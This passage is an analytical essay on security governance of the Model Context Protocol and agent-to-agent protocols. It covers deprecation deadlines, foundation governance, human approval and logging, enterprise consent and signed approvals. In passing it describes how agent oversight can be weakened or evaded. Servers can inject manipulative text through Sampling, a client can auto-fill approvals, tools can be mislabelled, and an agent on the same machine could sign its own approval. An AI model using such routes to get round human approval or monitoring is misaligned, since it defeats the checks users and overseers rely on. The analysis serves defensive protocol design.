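Bucknall and colleagues argue that security becomes harder to add the longer a protocol goes without it. Some obstacles are practical, such as keeping services running during the change. Others are economic, such as the reluctance to be the first to upgrade, which Ozment and Schechter modelled. People used to an insecure version may also refuse to pay for a secure one they would have bought if it had been the only choice. Upgrades can be slow. The IPv6 address system, for example, dates from 1998 and still serves only about half of internet users.

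MCP may have less time to add security than the internet had. Researchers could identify more than 70,000 potential MCP servers within about fifteen months of its release, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of machines. Bucknall and colleagues claim to show only that the conditions for a security deficit exist, not that MCP already has one. They expect adding security to agent protocols to be at least as hard as it was for the internet. That may be too pessimistic, because browser makers have shown how much a few gatekeepers can change after a protocol is in use, and MCP has gatekeepers that the early internet lacked.

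Those gatekeepers also run the institutions around MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation limits its top membership tier to eight companies, currently Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board and one member of the technical committee. The next tier shares a single board seat, and the lower tiers have none. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed its first projects, can each veto changes to its charter.

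The foundation's board handles money, outreach and new projects, while MCP's own maintainers decide what to deprecate. MCP has two lead maintainers, who hold the position for life, and six core maintainers, and all of them work for those eight companies. Contributors have no way to remove them. At the IETF, by contrast, ten randomly chosen participants appoint many of the leaders, and a similar committee can remove them. (The IETF is less open in practice than on paper, since the most prolific tenth of its authors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts from 2010 to 2019.)

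Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could refuse a security measure that didn't suit their employers. They consider the counterargument that concentrated power may help security, because a small group can impose a safeguard. They answer that people may not accept even good decisions from a process they can't challenge.

The history of older protocols mostly supports the reply, at least on speed. Apple shortened certificate lifetimes on its own after certificate issuers had voted the change down, whereas nobody has had enough control over DNS to require signatures. But the OX dispute fits the worry just as well. A small group can raise the minimum safety requirements quickly or leave them unchanged, and outsiders can't do much about either.

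The foundation also brings the main rival client makers together, which could help them agree on a shared deadline, as browser makers did for TLS. However, a joint refusal to support older versions might draw scrutiny from competition regulators.

### Messages between agents

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation took it on in August 2026. Under version 1.0 of its specification, a client names the protocol version it wants in a header, and an agent that doesn't support that version must reply with an error. If the header is missing, the agent must assume version 0.3, because clients from that time didn't send one. An agent can also support several versions at once. These rules let any operator refuse an old version, but they don't set a date by which operators must do so.

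A deadline may be harder to enforce for A2A than for MCP. Users reach thousands of MCP servers through a few popular clients. A2A connects agents to each other, often from different companies, and there may be no party that could cut anyone off from many users by refusing to connect. The best option may be the foundation's technical committee, which oversees good practice across its projects and could recommend the same dates for A2A and MCP.

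### What governments have done

In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it has so far produced a concept paper on agent identity and authorization and a request for comments on agent security. Such documents collect ideas and aren't binding. The UN's telecommunications agency and a Chinese state research academy are also developing standards for agents.

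US security agencies have been more specific about MCP. Forkast reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on the protocol in May 2026 and that a joint advisory with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, followed in June. Both identify optional authentication and the transport for local servers as structural risks. The first comes from the word "OPTIONAL" in MCP's authorization text, and the second is the mechanism in the OX dispute. But companies can ignore guidance, and no government appears to have set a date by which agents or servers must drop an old version.

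Governments have more power as customers. The US order that federal websites support HTTPS, for example, had a deadline. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies or large companies could require verification or certification for critical MCP servers. An agency's contracts could also state that, from a set date, its agents will connect only to servers that require a login and support a recent protocol revision. A supplier that built this for one large customer would probably offer it to others.

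### If the floor rises too fast

A gatekeeper that demands too much too soon may drive developers to abandon the protocol. Before MCP, each pairing of an agent and a tool might need its own private connection, and companies can still build those. An agent that can run commands on a computer can also call a company's ordinary web interface without an MCP server.

Suppose that meeting a new requirement costs a server operator 30 units, and building a private connection to one client costs 12. Replacing MCP with private connections would cost 12 units if the operator's users all have the same client and 24 if they use two, so in both cases the operator leaves. With three clients, leaving costs 36, so the operator upgrades. Operators with a narrow audience, such as those who run internal company tools, would therefore leave first. If free software cut the cost of the requirement to 10, none of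 them would save by leaving.

There isn't much evidence on how many would leave. When AI companies retired models, only 8% of the migrations in Kim's data went to a different provider, but staying was easy because the old provider usually offered an obvious successor. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival protocol could compete with MCP now, because many companies that might back one already support MCP through the foundation. Private connections don't need such backing. Some developers would probably also turn to relay programs, as a Codex user did with Asana's new server. A relay keeps the connection working, but its security depends on whoever wrote it.

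A private connection can be at least as safe as one that uses MCP. A bank that links its own agent to its own database may check access more strictly than MCP requires. But outsiders can't examine a private connection, and later increases in the protocol's safety requirements wouldn't apply to it.

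## Whether a protocol version can require human approval and logging

An MCP server can refuse a request that lacks a valid token or doesn't follow a supported revision, but it can't check whether a person approved the request. Most human oversight happens inside the client or the server, where the other side can't see it. A new revision can require oversight, but clients and servers won't reject each other for omitting it because they can't detect the omission.

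### What the other side can check

Some safeguards are easier to check than others. The table covers five, with the rules that apply to them in the July 2026 revision.

| Safeguard | What the messages show | Can the other side verify it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what an agent may do | An access token with particular permissions | Yes | Servers that use authorization MUST check tokens |
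| Agent identity | The name the client gives, and its registration if it signs in | Partly | Clients SHOULD give a name, but nobody should rely on it for security |
| A way to stop a task | The cancellation, and the server's report of the result | Partly | Optional extension |
| Activity logs | At most a reference number | No | Clients SHOULD log tool use |
| User approval before an action | At most an answer from an unknown source | No | Applications SHOULD ask |

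Limits on what an agent can do are the easiest to enforce. Suppose a user gives an agent a token that only permits reading a calendar. The server can leave the tool that deletes events off the list it sends the agent, and refuse any call to it. The limit holds even if someone has tricked the agent, and it works without anyone monitoring it.

A new rule requiring servers to record which agent made each call would be weaker, because the records would contain whatever the clients wrote. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), clients report their own name and version, and the protocol does not verify them. Authorization provides a little more information because the token belongs to a registered client, but it identifies only the program, not the model behind it or the person using it.

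Under MCP's Tasks extension, a server can answer a call with a handle for long-running work, and the client can later ask it to stop that work by sending `tasks/cancel`. The client sees what the server reports, which may not match what the server is doing. A user who doubts the report can withdraw the agent's access, but a token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires.

The closest MCP comes to a checkable approval is letting the server ask the user a question through the client. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server replies to a call with "Delete 3 files?" and waits for the client to repeat the call with an answer. If a call depends on asking the user and the client has not declared that it can do so, the server MUST refuse the call. Since July, servers may ask such questions only while handling a request from the client, so a prompt always relates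 to something the user or their agent started. But the server receives only the answer, and the message would look the same if the client filled in "yes" without asking the user.

### How MCP words its consent rules

The overview of Model Context Protocol's July revision, in the draft from two weeks before release, contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." A host is the application that contains the client. This requirement is formally weaker than the SHOULD about confirmation prompts, though it sounds stricter, because the same page gives words like "must" their defined force "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals", and this "must" is in lower case. The page also states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications.

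The maintainers could capitalise the word in the next revision. This would not change any protocol messages, and a client that approved everything automatically would still connect to every server. The new wording might still matter, since a buyer could cite it in a contract. But compliance would be hard to test, because MCP's conformance tests score SDKs, while the confirmation prompt normally comes from the application built on top of the SDK.

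A narrower rule might require approval only for dangerous tools. Servers can already label a tool as read-only or destructive, and clients can use the labels to decide when to request approval. Unlabeled tools count as potentially destructive by default, but clients vary in how strictly they apply this. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warned in March that a server can label a tool read-only "and delete your files anyway", and advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing instead. A rule based on these labels would depend on servers to label tools accurately and on clients to request approval, and neither could verify that the other had done so.

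### How often people read what they approve

Even a perfectly enforced approval rule would achieve little if people approved everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate does not by itself show that users approve carelessly, because most prompts concern routine commands that people should approve.

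In a more informative controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

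Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a program that judges each command and blocks the ones that look harmful. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier had let through, so the two together would have stopped

(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%.

Human review on top of the classifier would have added about half a percentage point.

The experiment may understate how careful people are, because the testers had no stake in the projects they worked on. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it used the study to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts. The classifier has done so by default in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026, unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. Anthropic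 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Data from real use suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. People who choose the classifier may differ in other ways, and a model did the grading.

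Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described "approval fatigue". Many users avoid it by turning the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A protocol rule requiring a prompt for every tool call would therefore probably make each prompt less useful and lead more people to look for ways around them.

People seem to pay more attention to approval requests when they are rarer and cover bigger decisions. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. For much the same reason, Google kept Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites off by default until few users would see it often.

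If MCP's maintainers required human approval for every call, Claude Code's default setting would arguably break the rule. A user who leaves the classifier on has given general consent, but no person approves each action. A strict approval rule is unlikely because MCP's leading companies are moving towards automated checks.

### What Sampling offered and what replaces it

Deprecation can also reduce oversight. Sampling, which MCP's maintainers deprecated in July 2026, gave users a place to review what a server asked of a language model. Suppose a server helps a law firm to summarise contracts. With Sampling it worked like this:

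1. The server asked the client for a summary and sent the prompt it wanted the model to receive.
2. The client could show the prompt to the user, who could edit it, for example to remove a client's name.
3. The client ran the prompt on a model of its own choice.
4. The client could show the user the summary before the server received it.

All of this review was a SHOULD in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026). The overview of the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also stated that users must explicitly approve any sampling request, again with "must" in lower case. The July draft no longer included that principle.

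The official advice is now for the server to call a model provider itself. *Sampling*, Model Context Protocol's guide for TypeScript SDK developers, shows the server doing this with its own API key, which identifies it to the provider. The law firm would no longer see the prompt, choose the model or check the summary before the server used it, and the firm might not know which company had received the contract.

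Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives the official reasons for deprecating Sampling. Few clients had supported it since its release in November 2024, servers could get the same result by calling a provider directly, and it was hard to implement well, partly because of human approval. Van Gent also argues that the change is "net positive" for security, because Sampling let a server send the client's model text that could manipulate it or extract data. Dumbris, in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, adds that Palo Alto Networks researchers had documented several such attacks, including one that ran up the user's model costs.

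The security argument is sound but limited. With Sampling, a server could ask the client to add context from the user's other servers, which a server that calls a provider itself doesn't receive. But Van Gent's claim that deprecation introduces no new security concerns seems too strong, because deprecation moves honest servers from a route that a user could inspect to one that a user can't.

In practice the loss is small. Hardly anyone used the reviewed route, and a dishonest server could always have sent the contract to any provider it liked, so the minimum level of security didn't fall. Users did lose the chance of better oversight from clients that chose to offer it. It is also discouraging that human approval made Sampling hard to build, which kept adoption low, and that low adoption then became a reason to retire it. Any safeguard that requires work from client developers could be retired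 for the same reason if a route without it is available. Servers could at least tell users which provider receives their data, though users would have to trust the server to be truthful.

### What Logging recorded

Logging let a server send the client messages about its work, each with a severity level. The maintainers deprecated it alongside Sampling and can remove both from any revision published on or after 28 July 2027. Van Gent's reasons are that ordinary logging tools already do the job better and that the feature was not worth its complexity. Local servers should instead write to standard error, a stream for diagnostic messages, which the program that launched the server can read. For remote servers, the suggested replacement is OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does.

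Little changes for local servers, because the client starts them and can still read their messages. A remote server's records normally go to its operator's monitoring system, and the client's side sees them only if the operator shares them. According to the guide to Model Context Protocol's official Python SDK, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." Dumbris points out that companies could previously collect the server's messages through the same authenticated channel as the tool calls, and will have to build their audit trails elsewhere.

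But Logging was already a poor audit trail. It contained only what the server reported, so the server's operator could hide something by leaving it out. Since July, a server also MUST NOT send log messages for a request unless the client asked for them in that request. The client can keep a better record itself, because it can log every call it sends and every reply it receives. Model Context Protocol already recommends this, although again only with a SHOULD. Such a record can't show what the server did to produce its reply, such as which other systems it contacted.

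The July revision makes it a little easier for an investigator to find the entries for the same tool call in the client's and the server's logs. It standardises where to put a trace identifier, a number that travels with a request. The server can see whether a request includes the number, but not whether the client stored anything. A missing entry could mean that the call never happened or that somebody deleted the record.

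Deprecating Logging reduces oversight less than deprecating Sampling does, even though it sounds worse. The protocol lacks a rule requiring servers to keep records and show them to the people affected, but Logging never contained one.

### Replacing users' consent with a company's policy

MCP's enterprise authorization extension removes a different kind of prompt, the screen where a user agrees to connect an agent to a server. Normally each employee does this for each server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the company decides centrally, through the identity provider that already handles its staff's logins:

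1. An employee logs in to the client with their work account.
2. The client asks the identity provider for permission to use a particular server on the employee's behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, for example whether the employee belongs to the right group, and issues a signed statement.
4. The client exchanges the statement for an access token at the server's authorization server, and then calls tools as usual.

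The extension became stable in June 2026. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, lists Okta as the first identity provider to support it, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and servers from Asana, Atlassian, Linear and others. Carleton argues that when employees consent individually, security teams cannot apply a consistent policy or see who has connected what. Employees can also mistakenly link a personal account to a work tool. Tabata and Obuchi (2026), in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, add that constant requests lead to "consent fatigue", in which people approve blindly. Central control also lets an administrator withdraw a departing employee's access to every server at once.

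However, WorkOS notes that server developers sometimes used the consent screen to ask which account, workspace and permissions the agent should have. These choices now have to come from the signed statement, and when a server asks Claude to log in, Claude gets a token silently and retries the call. WorkOS also quotes an engineer at Ramp, a finance software company, whose 2,000 employees start with their tools already connected. In a system like that, one wrong group setting could connect thousands of agents to data they shouldn't reach.

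Having an administrator decide instead of each employee looks like a good trade for companies, because employees who click through a screen add little protection and an administrator at least makes each decision once, with time to think. Anthropic's figures concern prompts for commands, so they support this only indirectly. It would be a bad trade for private individuals, who have no security team to decide for them, and MCP's documentation describes individual consent as "ideal" for consumer applications.

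With ordinary consent, the user clicks on a page that belongs to the server's side, so the server has some evidence of the click. The extension replaces that evidence with the company's signature. Anthropic's guide for server developers also allows Claude, rather than the customer's identity provider, to issue the signed statement. The server can check that signature too, but it then relies on the maker of the client. In every case, the server's authorization server can still apply its own limits before it issues a token.

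Agreeing to connect a server is different from approving what the agent does with it. Emilia Protocol, a vendor of signed receipts for agent actions, notes that a stored login shows the user once agreed to the connection, but not that they authorised today's wire transfer. Another official MCP extension covers background programs that run with no person present, so they have no consent screen to remove.

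### A signed approval, step by step

A server could check a user's approval if the approval came with a signature that the agent couldn't produce. Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies this idea to purchases, with signed records that it calls mandates. A simplified version for a bank's MCP server might work as follows, when a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for $480:

1. The agent calls the bank's payment tool. The bank replies with the exact details, "Pay $480 to Harlow Plumbing", and a random number that it will accept only once.
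2. The user's phone displays the details. The user approves with a fingerprint.
3. The phone signs the details and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the phone. The bank received the matching public key when the user opened the account.
4. The client repeats the call and attaches the signed record.
5. The bank checks that the signature fits the public key, that the amount and payee match the call, and that nobody has used the random number before. If any check fails, it refuses to pay.

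Unlike a confirmation prompt, a signed approval lets the bank check for consent and refuse the payment without it. A client that skips the approval can't complete the payment, and neither can an agent that changes the amount to $4,800, because the signature covers the original amount. The random number stops anyone from sending the same approval twice. A protocol revision could make the signature a MUST for certain calls, and servers could enforce it.

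The signature proves that someone used the user's key to approve those exact details, but not that the user read them. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers would have put a valid signature on a dangerous command. The signature also doesn't show that the invoice was genuine, since an attacker who planted a fake one would get a valid signature for it. The bank has to assume that the phone displayed the same text that it signed.

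Where the key is stored matters most, because an agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to sign for itself. The record then doesn't prove that the user approved anything. MCP's planned proof of possession for tokens doesn't solve this, because it shows which program sent the request, not whether a person agreed.

Users who don't want to approve every purchase could sign a limit instead, such as "up to $200 on office supplies this week". A shop can check that a single order fits the limit, but it can't see what the agent has bought elsewhere. If the agent visits five shops, each of them could accept a $200 order, and the user would spend

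5 × $200 = $1,000.

A party that sees all the payments, such as the user's bank, has to keep the running total. Other kinds of actions may have no such party, so an agent with permission to share "up to ten files" could share ten through each server it uses.

Signatures can also cover automated checks. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes an open-source program that checks each tool call against a company's written policy and produces a signed record of the tools called and the policy decisions. The program can run in a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read or change. An outsider can then confirm that the approved policy was in force without trusting the company's logs.

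Siddique, who promotes the project, acknowledges its limits. The record doesn't show that the policy was a good one, and it doesn't yet cover what the tool server did after receiving the call. The record also relies on the chip maker. Researchers have extracted the signing keys from current processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine.
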